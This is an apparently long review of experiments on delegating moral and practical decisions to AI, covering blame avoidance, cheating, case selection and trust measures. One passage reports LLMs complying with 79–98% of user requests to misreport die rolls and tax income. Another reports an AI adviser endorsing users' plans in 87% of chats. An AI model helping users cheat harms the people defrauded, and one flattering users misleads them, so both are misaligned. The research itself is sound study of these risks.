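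Most people still made the decision themselves, so these results show only that they found the AI a more acceptable delegate than a stranger. Some might have avoided delegating to a human to spare that person an unpleasant choice. Hüholt and Szech tested this with 592 more Americans and told some of them that the human delegate had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. The share who delegated to a human was 11.6% with that assurance and 11% without it, while the share who delegated to the AI was 18.6%.

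If people delegate to escape guilt, they should delegate more often when every option feels harmful. The experiment tested this by asking half the students to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, and the other half to choose which charity to support. Delegation to the AI hardly changed, at 17.7% for making a donation and 16.2% for destroying a voucher. Delegation to a person rose from 4.5% to 9.0%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

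People who found the decision difficult were more likely to delegate. In the second experiment, 41% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 17% of those who called it very easy. Those who found it difficult may have wanted relief from a painful choice. Another possible reason is that someone who can't decide between two charities gives up less by letting another party pick.

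### Wanting less responsibility, or believing in the AI?

Hüholt and Szech argue that people used the AI to shed responsibility, because delegation to it rose when the donation was real, which made the decision matter more. But delegation to humans fell, which they had not expected. Someone who only wanted to avoid responsibility should have accepted either delegate. Their explanation is that people feel they should decide themselves if a human is going to decide, whereas an AI gives them a respectable reason not to.

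After choosing, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how responsible they wanted to be and felt, and how strong a moral obligation they had to decide. They also rated how capable AI was of making good moral decisions. The regression results imply these averages:

| Delegate offered | Participant's choice | Responsibility | AI's moral capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Kept the decision | 3.97 | 2.41 |
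| Person | Delegated | 3.21 | 2.76 |
| AI | Kept the decision | 4.13 | 2.42 |
| AI | Delegated | 3.13 | 3.50 |

People who delegated reported less responsibility than people who didn't, and this gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. But people who delegated to an AI reported almost as much responsibility as those who delegated to a person. The gap was larger mostly because people who chose not to delegate to the AI reported the most responsibility of all. The ratings also can't establish that delegating made people feel less responsible, because those who wanted little responsibility may have been more likely to delegate.

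The capability ratings are more informative. Hüholt and Szech assigned the delegates at random, so people offered an AI should have started with the same opinion of AI as everyone else, but they ended up with a higher one. They rated AI 2.81 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, compared with 2.47 in both cases among people offered a human delegate. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief, in which people persuade themselves that the AI is capable so that they can delegate with a clear conscience. Psychologists call the ambiguity that makes this possible "moral wiggle room".

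The same pattern of higher ratings could arise without self-deception. Participants knew nothing about the AI, so they may have looked for clues in the experiment itself. Researchers seem to vouch for an AI more when they let it direct real donations than when they only ask people to imagine it. The difference between real and hypothetical donations was also small, at less than a fifth of a point.

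The students' explanations suggest that they chose the AI more because they trusted its decisions than to avoid blame. In the first experiment, 400 people were offered each kind of delegate, and those who delegated could give more than one reason. Of the 68 who chose the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who chose a person, one expected a better decision and 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. The number who wanted to hand over responsibility was therefore about the same for both delegates, and most of the AI's lead came from people who said it would make a better decision.

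Hüholt and Szech regard such answers as possible rationalisations. The AI had no special moral insight, since it only imitated other participants' choices. But participants didn't know this, and nothing in their answers shows insincerity. The experiments are strong evidence that people would rather pass a moral decision to an AI than to a stranger, but much weaker evidence that they do so to avoid blame.

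### Does delegating to a machine reduce punishment?

Nobody could punish the participants in the charity experiments. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) added the possibility of punishment in a paid experiment with 149 people at a German university between February and May 2019. Participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the delegate was another participant. For others, it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

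The person whose bonus was at stake could then add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or deduct up to €4 from it. This person set an amount in advance for each combination of choice and result. After a failure, the average adjustments were:

| Delegate available | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Person | +€0.73 | +€0.83 |
| Algorithm | +€0.85 | +€1.30 |

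Decision-makers received significantly more money after an algorithm's failure than after their own, but not significantly more after a human delegate's failure. This suggests that delegating to a machine can spare people some blame, but Feier and colleagues report no test of whether the algorithm protected people more than a human delegate did. The difference between the two effects is only about 35 cents, with about 75 people in each group.

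Participants also did little to exploit this leniency. They delegated to the algorithm 56.2% of the time and to a person 46.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of puzzles people thought they had got wrong did predict delegation. The reward for delegating to the algorithm may have been too small to notice. The leniency was worth about 44 cents after a failure, and failures happened a little over 40% of the time, so someone who foresaw it could expect to gain only about 20 cents.

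Other experiments suggest that using an algorithm protects people less from blame, or even reduces others' goodwill towards them. In *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) studied agents who made a risky investment for someone else, the principal. The agent could decide alone or use an algorithm, and the principal then rewarded or penalised the agent, either before or after learning how the investment had turned out. When principals knew the outcome, it strongly influenced their judgement, regardless of whether the agent or the algorithm had made the choice.

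Agents relied on the algorithm just as much, and took the same amount of risk, whether the principal judged them before or after seeing the result. Agents who wanted protection from blame for bad luck would have had most reason to use it when the principal saw the result first, so this counts against blame avoidance as a main motive, at least for investments.

In *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), lenders were more willing to delegate a lending decision to an algorithm than to a person. Borrowers repaid less when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, and explained that a lender who delegated had shown little effort or involvement. People who delegate can evidently lose credit for a kind act as well as avoid blame for a harmful one.

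Working alongside an AI may also increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a bad moral outcome, observers held a human more responsible if their teammate was an AI than if it was another person. The proposed explanation is that the AI seems less autonomous than the human. If observers see it as a tool, only the human is left to blame. This need not contradict the leniency that Feier and colleagues found, because the decision-makers in their study had handed over the whole task.

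People don't necessarily turn to an algorithm when a decision is unpleasant, either. In a spring 2018 experiment reported in *Blame the Machine?* (2022), Maasland and Weißmüller asked 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany to imagine being an executive who had to predict employees' future performance. They told some participants that the company would promote the highest scorers, and others that it would dismiss the lowest. Participants could use an algorithm's predictions instead of their own, as in the forecasting experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, and better predictions improved their chances of winning a gift voucher.

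For dismissals, 25% of participants used the algorithm, compared with 21% for promotions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Letting participants watch the algorithm make ten practice predictions, and see its mistakes, had a much larger effect, cutting its use from 30% to 15%. However, nobody in the experiment really lost a job, so participants had little guilt or blame to escape.

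### Cheating through a machine

People may have more to hide when they profit from a decision. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine than when they act themselves. The project began in 2022 and grew to 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

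The basic task was to report ten die rolls shown on a screen. Each report paid as many cents as the number reported, so people could earn more by lying. The true rolls were worth 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time paid 60. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program to do it. Köbis and colleagues varied the form of the instructions:

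| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

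People cheated most when they could ask for money without saying how to get it. They did this with a dial that had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. Carelessness may therefore explain some of the apparent cheating, but not all of it. Between a third and a half of the people who moved away from accuracy chose maximum profit, while random settings would have put only a sixth of them there. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported instead of these categories.

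A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. This is a better test of blame avoidance, because people who want to avoid blame should delegate more when their instructions can be vague. Köbis and colleagues predicted this pattern, but delegation rates were similar across methods, at 53% when people had to write rules, 51% when they could pick training examples and 50% when they could set a goal. Those who delegated were about as dishonest under each method as people in the first study. So the vaguer methods changed what people asked for, but not how many chose to delegate.

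People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, so vague instructions cannot explain the drop in honesty from 95% to 75%, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. Setting a dishonest rule in advance may feel less like lying than misreporting a number on the screen, or people may feel less responsible when something else files the report. The study did not include a human delegate who followed the same rules, so the effect may not be specific to machines.

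### The same instructions to a person and a machine

People can instruct large language models in ordinary language, which made that comparison possible. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a chatbot to report their die rolls. By their own account, they asked for cheating in about a quarter of cases, and they did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than the human. This is strong evidence that the high cheating rates in the first two studies came largely from the form of the instructions.

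A fourth study, with 695 people, replaced the dice with income from a sorting task. Participants had to declare this income and pay 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Because everyone wrote instructions for both the machine and the human, some may have kept them similar to appear consistent, which would hide part of any preference for cheating through machines.

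When told to cheat fully, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time in the die task and 61% in the tax task, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Human agents complied 42% and 26% of the time, even though they could earn a bonus for following the instructions.

In another test with the dice, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. General reminders about honesty had limited effect on the three newer models. The most effective measure was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting the rolls. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not hold for current systems.

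Machines' obedience shows how much damage a dishonest instruction can do, but it doesn't explain why people delegate. In a supplementary study more relevant to that question, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. People chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. They may have felt less guilty about hiring a dishonest machine, or they may have expected it to cheat more reliably. But after trying all the options, 74% of participants in each of the die and tax studies said they would rather do such a task themselves in future, which fits the wish to keep control.

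### Paying for a go-between

The clearest sign that some people use AI to ease their conscience comes from an experiment in which they gave up time to involve it. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman used a dictator game, in which one participant divides $10 with another who has no say. The person dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% did, even though it made the experiment take much longer.

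People who involved ChatGPT gave away significantly less money than those who didn't. People with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve it, so selfish people being drawn to the AI doesn't explain the difference. This fits the idea that generous people felt guiltier about keeping the money and so had more reason to share that guilt with the AI. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it.

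Vague instructions are a less likely explanation here than in the die task, because ChatGPT's role was to carry out the transfer. That role also makes the experiment only partly about delegation, since people seem to have wanted a go-between more than a decision-maker. Some may also have been curious about ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman included a version with an ordinary computer program in its place to isolate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility, but an ordinary program is less interesting to try, so curiosity could also affect the comparison.

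An earlier dictator game found no such effect. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), participants divided money jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty they felt, and had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on how they divided the money. However, the experimenter assigned the partners. If only some people find it easier to be selfish with a machine involved, their behavior is easier to detect when participants can choose whether to use one, because assignment averages their results with everyone else's.

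## Do people delegate the right decisions?

When people face many decisions, it matters which ones they delegate as well as how often they delegate. Suppose Anna and Ben each have ten cases to decide, and each would get five right alone. An algorithm gets 80% right, whichever cases it receives. Both delegate five cases, but Anna hands over the five she would get wrong, while Ben picks five at random.

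joint accuracy = share kept × own accuracy on those cases + share delegated × algorithm's accuracy on those cases

- Anna: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%
- Ben: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%

Both have a delegation rate of 50%. Anna does better than the algorithm would alone, whereas Ben would have done better to delegate everything.

### People misjudge which cases they can handle

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found that people doing an image-classification task gained little from delegating to an AI, while an AI that delegated to people did much better. An earlier version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), describes the experiments in detail.

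In August 2018, 449 workers on Mechanical Turk labelled 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. They earned 50 cents plus 5 cents for each correct answer. Some could delegate any image to GoogLeNet, a neural network whose overall accuracy they knew. They did not see its answer but earned the 5 cents if it was right.

| Who classified the images | Accuracy |
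|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Best possible division of the images | 89.9% |

Fügener and colleagues simulated delegation by the AI after the experiment, pairing the network with each of 146 people who had labelled every image. They used the person's answer whenever the network's estimated chance of being right was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

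People delegated few images and chose them poorly. Letting them delegate raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and in a repeat of that condition participants delegated only 13% of the images. Delegating that many at random would have raised the accuracy of people working alone by about 0.7 points, while delegating only images they would have got wrong would have raised it by about 8.

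The repeat was part of a second experiment, in which 453 workers also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Fügener and colleagues advised some of them to delegate every image they rated below 4. These workers delegated 34% of images but were only 76.7% accurate, compared with 74.8% for those who got no advice. When the experimenters applied the rule automatically, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI's alone.

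People were right more often when they were more certain. Without advice, they were right about 43% of the images they kept with the lowest certainty rating and 87% of those they kept with the highest. But among images that fewer than 70% of people could classify, average certainty hardly varied with difficulty. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, an accurate sense of what they do and do not know. The benefit of delegating was also limited because images that were hard for people tended to be hard for the AI too. The figures in the table imply that the AI was right about roughly 64% of the images people got wrong, compared with 77% overall.

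Fügener and colleagues also conclude, less convincingly, that algorithm aversion was not the problem, because people delegated the images they felt unsure about and readily followed the suggested rule. But the average participant could have delegated all 100 images and scored 77% with less work. In a later experiment in February 2021, accuracy was only about 53%, yet half of the participants delegated at most one image. They may have overestimated themselves, or felt that they were being paid to do the work. Poor metaknowledge can explain why people delegated the wrong images, but they may also have been reluctant to delegate at all.

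The 2021 experiment tested whether feedback would help. After each image, some of the 289 participants saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. This barely changed their delegation or accuracy. But accuracy was low enough to suggest that many participants were careless, so the result is only weak evidence that feedback doesn't help.

### When an AI chooses which cases to pass on

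The AI's advantage depended on confidence scores that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. GoogLeNet's scores implied an average accuracy of 76.9%, almost exactly its true accuracy. Fügener and colleagues then tried lower-resolution images, which cut the AI's accuracy to 54%; people averaged 48%. When images with an AI confidence score below 0.5 were passed to people, accuracy was still about 63%.

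Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people to questions that tested specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading of long documents and detection of deception. The researchers then used confidence ratings to decide whose answer to accept, so participants did not choose whether to delegate. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination 69.3%.

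Delegating to people could have gained less in the 2026 task than in the 2018 one, but that explains only a little of the difference in results. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 12.9% for GoogLeNet in 2018. Delegating to people gained 10 of the possible 12.9 points in 2018, but only 0.4 of the possible 8.9 in 2026. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person. The 2018 result therefore does not establish that AIs in general delegate better than people.

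### Experts who can watch the AI work

People might choose better if they know the subject and can see how the AI performs. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI, Take the Wheel* with 23 experienced quiz players and 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best teams in two tournaments shared $600 in gift cards. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer without consulting anyone. A correct answer earned 10 points, while an early wrong one lost the team 5 and shut it out of the question. Teams could stop the AI from answering on its own by muting it for the rest of the game.

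Muting the AI raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, which captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every question and answer in advance. But teams muted it at the best moment only 9% of the time; they were too late 73% of the time and too early 18%. The ninth team, one of the strongest, muted too aggressively and lost points the AI would have earned.

These players seem to have done much better than the image workers, but they had an easier choice because they had to decide when an AI teammate had become a liability, not which individual questions to give it. Gor and colleagues also had to estimate what would have happened without muting, and could not know whether a human would have answered a question that the AI got wrong early.

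On other questions, the players took advice. They agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs and then gave a final answer. The advice raised their accuracy from 42.8% to 81.7%. When the AIs disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one, from 27% to 75% over the rounds. But if one AI shared a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

People's beliefs about the AI affect what they delegate, as do their beliefs about themselves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used scripted AI answers in grammar, travel and image-question tasks, and found that people delegated more when they were more confident that the AI would be right. People who misjudge where the AI is strong will therefore tend to send it the wrong cases.

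Even someone who correctly judges how well she and an algorithm perform on average may be unable to tell individual cases apart. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models this mathematically. A person groups cases that look the same to her and delegates a whole group if the algorithm does better on average in that group. She will then delegate some cases she would have decided better herself, and keep some the algorithm would have decided better.

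The most accurate algorithm may therefore not be the best delegate. Suppose a traveller books equal numbers of personal and business trips, and chooses well for 75% of the personal trips and 85% of the business trips. She can tell the two kinds apart, but she can't predict which trips within each kind she will get wrong.

| | Personal trips | Business trips | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the traveller |
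|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Agent B | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 90% |

With either agent, she should delegate personal trips and book business trips herself. Agent B's weakness on business trips then costs her nothing.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate?

In Zhu and colleagues' negotiation experiment, people decided on every turn whether to use an AI. They traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each player received $10 plus a bonus, which depended on their gains and averaged $4.50. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the version called the Delegate made moves without the player's approval.

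In a survey, 44% of participants said they would want the AI as an Advisor in future games, 19% as a Delegate and 15% as a Coach, while 21% wanted no AI. They may not have known that their preferences would mean earning less money, because the instructions did not reveal how well the AI played.

The evidence that groups did best with the Delegate is weak. Zhu and colleagues compared their groups with 72 groups that had no AI in an earlier experiment and achieved 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the Delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. The Delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for making three comparisons. Individuals also gained most with the Delegate, but that estimate was not significant even before correction.

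An 8.4-point gain also looks too large. When AIs played all three positions in simulations, they achieved 59.5%, only 5.8 points more than the human groups. The estimated gain from the Delegate is larger than that, even though people used it for less than half of their offers and about a quarter of their replies to other players' offers. They may have delegated the turns on which the AI helped most, or chance may have inflated the estimate.

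Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to people diluting good suggestions from the Advisor and the Coach. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the Advisor, more often shrinking than enlarging them. With the Coach, they revised their own offers only 30.5% of the time. In all three roles, accepted offers made with the AI's help created more joint value than those people made alone, though the difference was significant only for the Advisor. But players chose when to use the AI, so the comparison doesn't show how much it would have helped on the other turns. The AI also took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to consider its advice.

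### Using algorithms more, or using them better?

Many attempts to improve delegation aim to make people use algorithms more. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting where people used the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. If half of people used an algorithm initially, effects of these sizes would raise that share to about 60% and 73%, respectively.

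Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective. Neither would help someone tell which cases to delegate. Suppose Anna and Ben respond to such a message by delegating seven of their ten cases instead of five. Ben's accuracy rises from 65% to 71%, because the algorithm is more accurate than his own guesses. Anna's falls from 90% to 86%, because she had already delegated every case she would have got wrong, and the two she adds are cases she would have got right. Ben is still far less accurate than Anna was when she delegated five.

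*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two paid experiments in which experts made repeated predictions in their own field and could delegate each one to an AI. Some first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions. The explanation improved their judgement of their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively.

Another approach is to pay people to think for themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the fact that checking an AI's answer takes effort. If only correct answers earn money, a person who cares about pay and effort should accept the AI's answer when

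AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort / pay for a correct answer

Suppose a participant earns 6 pence for a correct answer and would give up 0.6 pence to avoid the effort of working one out. It then makes sense for her to accept an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than she is, even though this lowers accuracy. A bonus for correct answers reached independently can make up for the effort.

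The experiment gave 180 Americans five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with help from a neural network. For each image, they saw the network's suggested label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the image themselves. Because they saw the label before choosing, they were taking advice rather than delegating. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves and the network's confidence was low.

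| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI tends to beat people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's label less often, even on images where the AI was better. But their accuracy on those images rose, which suggests they were still using the AI. Some participants admitted choosing to classify an image themselves and then entering the AI's label to collect the bonus.

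The targeted bonus seems to have improved selection, but the evidence that it raised overall accuracy is much weaker than Holstein and colleagues report. They give a standardised difference of 0.09 and a t-statistic of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is far from significant. Their method of weighting participants probably overstated how much information the data contained. By the same check, even the 7.4-point gain on images where people tend to beat the AI could be due to chance, though the fall in acceptance could not.

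The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They gave roughly 15.4 correct answers each (accuracy multiplied by the number of images completed), compared with 16.3 without a bonus and 17.0 with a bonus on every image.

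## Does stated trust predict actual delegation?

Researchers and companies often ask people how much they trust an algorithm, because a questionnaire is far cheaper than an experiment with real payments. The answers predict delegation only if people who report more trust also hand over more decisions. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies of automation that measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

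Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied how accurate the automation was. Greater accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. For example, if improving an aid raised average trust from 60 to 80 on a 100-point scale, people might go from using it in 60% of cases to 70%. Someone judging by the trust ratings alone would correctly conclude that people rely more on the better aid, but would overestimate how much their behaviour changed. The ratings might still not help predict which of two people with the same aid will rely on it more.

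### How small is the correlation?

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) tested a new questionnaire on 385 people in the UK in 2025. Each participant read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor in the next few days and waiting for the problem to pass. They then read advice from OpenAI's o3 model and chose again. Afterwards they rated statements such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". Participants were taking advice on hypothetical cases, so their own health didn't depend on their choices.

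146 participants made a first choice that differed from the AI's advice, so they had the chance to switch. The correlation between trust and switching was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.49. The correlation was weaker for two broader questionnaires, at 0.24 for the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, the best-known scale in the field, and 0.07 for a scale of people's general propensity to trust technology.

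Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link in a different task in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 11 of the students. Participants earned a flat £3 however well they did. About half made a first prediction before seeing the advice, so the researchers could also count how often they switched to the AI's prediction.

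Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves, a correlation of r also implies that

chance that the more trusting of two people relies more = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where the arcsine is in radians. Trust scores that had nothing to do with reliance would pick the right person 50% of the time.

| Trust questionnaire | Measure of reliance | Correlation | Share of variation | More trusting person relies more |
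|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in this health advice | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.35 | 12% | 61% |
| Trust in Automated Systems Survey | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| Propensity to trust technology | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% |
| Trust in the student-support AI | Agreeing with the AI | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| Trust in the student-support AI | Switching to the AI's advice | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |

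The percentages in the last column are only approximate, especially for the health study, where each person made a single yes-or-no choice about switching.

Even these modest correlations may overstate how well trust predicts behaviour, because participants in both studies rated their trust after deciding and may have adjusted their ratings to match their decisions. A company that surveys people before giving them a new tool would need the ratings to predict later behaviour, which is harder.

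Some influences also seem to affect trust and reliance separately. In the student-support task, people who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust in the AI but did not follow it more. When people had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, they accepted wrong advice more often, but their average reported trust hardly changed, so measuring only trust would have missed the increase in over-reliance.

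### More trust in the adviser, similar decisions

A paid experiment found a large difference in trust but no detectable difference in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and some had no discussion. The final sample of 572 people included the human advisers.

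Participants rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human one (d = 0.92). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human 74% of the time. Yet donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, with no statistically significant differences. Under the researchers' assumptions about how large a difference might be, the data were about five times as likely if the AI and the human had the same effect on donations as if their effects differed.

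The content of the advice may explain much of this. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who followed either would make similar decisions even if they trusted one more. The AI also endorsed the participant's plans, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Agreeing with people may win their trust without giving them a reason to change their minds.

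The experiment tested advice-taking, so it is not evidence about delegation. Comparing the average donation in each group also does not show whether the people who trusted their adviser most followed its suggestions most closely.

In another experiment, people's reported trust and their behavior agreed on average. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o that seemed more or less human. Participants then chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI in a game with real payments. Overall, the more humanlike design increased neither the points they entrusted nor the trust they reported. It did increase reported trust among Brazilians, while one humanlike version lowered it among Japanese participants, but each version had only about 100 users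 per country.

### Beliefs about the task predict paid delegation

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, the 2026 experiment with scripted AI answers, is the best test of whether trust predicts delegation itself. Its 240 American participants first filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation. Each then faced 30 decisions, ten each about grammar, travel plans and images. Each time, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance. After every decision, they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

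The results imply that if a participant had a 50% chance of delegating, believing the AI was 10 percentage points more likely to be right would raise that chance to about 55%. Believing it was 40 points more likely to be right would raise the chance from 50% to about 67%.

General trust also predicted delegation. If the same participant scored one point higher on the five-point trust scale, her chance of delegating would rise to about 57%, even if she thought the AI was no more accurate. More trusting people also started each task expecting the AI to be right about 7 to 8 percentage points more often. With that effect included, her chance of delegating at the start of a task would rise to about 60%.

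This result is compatible with the correlation of 0.07 for general trust in the health study, although it looks stronger. In the health study, general trust scores had a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. If scores varied as much among these participants, an effect of this size would mean a correlation of only about 0.1 between general trust and a single decision. With thousands of decisions, the researchers could detect a relationship that a study with 146 decisions could easily miss. Their estimate is still imprecise, and the direct effect of trust was only just statistically significant.

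Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy also left much of their delegation unexplained. With the same belief about accuracy, a participant who had a 50% chance of delegating a grammar question would have had about a 69% chance of delegating a travel question and about a 76% chance of delegating an image question. People may have wanted to avoid the work of planning a trip, or they may have felt less able to answer the travel and image questions themselves.

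The beliefs were also often inaccurate. The AI answered 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the image questions correctly, but after each result participants changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, prescribes. They also seemed to carry their impressions from one task to the next. A participant who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher than someone else's started the next with a belief about 3 points higher.

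That carry-over may arise partly because some people expect more of AI in every task. It almost disappeared when the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, although this comparison probably understates the carry-over.

### Why isn't the link stronger?

A person's general opinion of technology may have little to do with whether she trusts a particular recommendation. The health study supports this explanation, since the most specific questionnaire correlated most strongly with reliance. Its advantage over the scale of general propensity to trust is very unlikely to be chance, according to a standard test for comparing correlations within one sample. Its advantage over the Trust in Automated Systems Survey is less certain (p ≈ 0.09).

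But some of the specific questionnaire's advantage comes from asking almost directly about the behaviour. People who have just followed advice will tend to agree that they feel comfortable following it. As a question gets closer to "did you follow the advice?", the answers will correlate better with reliance but explain less about why people rely on the advice.

Estimates of accuracy on a particular task avoid this problem, because someone can believe that an AI is usually right and still decide for herself. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, also found that what people knew about accuracy mattered more than their trust scores. They gave 149 participants a scripted AI to help them identify patterns in pictures of geometric shapes. Participants' agreement with the AI matched the accuracy the researchers had told them to expect, but correlated only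 very weakly with their reported trust.

#### Measurement error

Random error in either measure would also weaken the correlation. The usual correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of behaviour measure)

where consistency is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from stable differences between people and not from chance. The trust part of the health questionnaire had a consistency of 0.94, so correcting for its errors raises the correlation only from 0.35 to 0.36. The behaviour is a more serious problem, because a single decision is a poor measure of how inclined someone is to rely on AI. If half the participants switched and their underlying inclinations followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 with the decision would correspond to about 0.44 with the inclination. Even that does not allow for the chance that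 the same person would have decided differently in another case.

Fifteen decisions are better than one, but they still leave a lot of room for chance. In the student-support task, participants agreed with the AI 73.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If everyone had the same 73.3% chance of agreeing in every case, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of

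√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15) ≈ 0.114, or 11.4 points

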